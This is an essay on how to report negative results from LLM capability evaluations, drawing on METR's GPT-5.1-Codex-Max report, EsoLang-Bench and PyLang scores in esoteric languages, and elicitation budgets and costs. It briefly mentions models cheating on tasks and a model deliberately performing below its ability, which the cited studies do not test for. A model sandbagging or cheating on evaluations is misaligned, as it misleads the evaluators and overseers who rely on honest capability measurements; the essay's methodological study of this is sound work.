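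Reports by outside evaluators give some idea of OpenAI's practice. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to running it in Codex, the company's coding software.

METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of how to support a negative result. METR concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely, over the following six months, to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive and spread without human help. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and then looked for reasons why this might be too low:

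- It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only a modest benefit beyond five million.
- It tried two other programs for running the model as an agent, and both seemed to do worse.
- It removed seven faulty tasks, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.
- It counted cheating as success, which raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes.

None of these changes would have altered the conclusion. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR didn't verify this. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability, and none of the programming-language studies tests for this.

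### Low scores are not limits on reasoning

The models that scored 0% to 11% on EsoLang-Bench had almost no trouble with the same problems in Python, and GPT-5.4 later solved nearly all of them in four of the esoteric languages when it had tools. A reader who sees only the low scores and the paper's subtitle, "Evaluating Genuine Reasoning in Large Language Models via Esoteric Programming Languages", could easily miss this and conclude that the models can't really reason.

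In their abstract, Sharma and Chopra describe the benchmark more narrowly, as a measure of how well models transfer problem-solving to languages outside their training data. The low scores are much better evidence about this transfer than about the models' general reasoning.

In the PyLang paper, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues write that models understand algorithms but "cannot express" them in unfamiliar languages. Sonnet 4.5 solved 58% of the PyLang problems, so "often fail to express" would fit the results better.

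Old results can mislead in the same way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines how academic papers in five applied fields report what models can do. It uses the term "publication elicitation gap" for published results reflecting weak test conditions, a problem that publication delays and limited access to models can worsen. The near-zero scores in Gleam and MoonBit came from models that are now well out of date, so citing the scores without naming the models could suggest that current models do equally badly.

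### Can a negative result ever be final?

One objection is that the claim that a model has a capability can't be disproved if there is no limit on elicitation. Whenever a model fails, someone can say that a better prompt, another thousand attempts or a little more training would have worked. By that standard, even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that draws every token at random, can program, because with enough attempts it would eventually produce correct code.

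Stating a budget answers most of this objection. "GPT-5.4 can't write Whitespace" is too vague to test, but another team could run the experiment and refute the claim that "from this prompt and without tools, GPT-5.4 solves fewer than one in ten of these Whitespace problems in 1,000 attempts each." Under METR's guidelines, evaluators similarly declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and METR suggests having another team try.

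A developer who wants a negative result can choose a small budget, so it makes sense to base the budget on the people the evaluator is worried about. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Another is for helping a well-resourced team develop new ones, and its example is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The first group might make a few hundred attempts with a public product. The second could also afford to fine-tune a stolen model.

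Evaluators can also commit to a number of attempts before they see any results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterward. Registering the number of attempts would make it harder for evaluators to stop at whichever number gave the answer they preferred.

Even a well-chosen budget goes out of date. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and someone can afford 114 attempts, which gives a 20% chance that at least one succeeds. If the price per attempt falls by a factor of ten, the same money buys 1,140 attempts and the chance rises to 90%, although the model hasn't changed. Reports of negative results should therefore include both the number of attempts and their cost, so that readers can update the conclusion when prices change.

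### What a report should state

A report on a model's performance in an unfamiliar language should give at least:

- the model version, the temperature and the full prompt, including any documentation, examples or snippets
- the number of attempts at each problem, how many succeeded, and what feedback the model saw between attempts
- the number of tests per problem, and whether the model could see them
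- the tools available, with any limits on time, tokens and submissions
- any training on the language, including the number and source of the examples and how closely they resemble the test problems
- confidence bounds, including for scores of zero, and whether they apply only to the problems tested or to others like them

A short version could read: "GPT-5.4 solved none of 80 Whitespace problems in eight attempts each at a temperature of 0.8. The prompt included the language's documentation but no solved examples, and the model had no tools or further training. A program had to pass six hidden tests. At 95% confidence, the average chance of success per attempt on these problems was below 0.47%."

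The corresponding statement for the agent study would be: "The model solved all 80 problems in one continuous session, with a file editor, unlimited use of an interpreter and up to three scored submissions per problem. It could reuse its earlier code, and each submission returned the number of hidden tests passed, out of six. The 95% confidence interval for its solve rate on similar problems is 95.4% to 100%."
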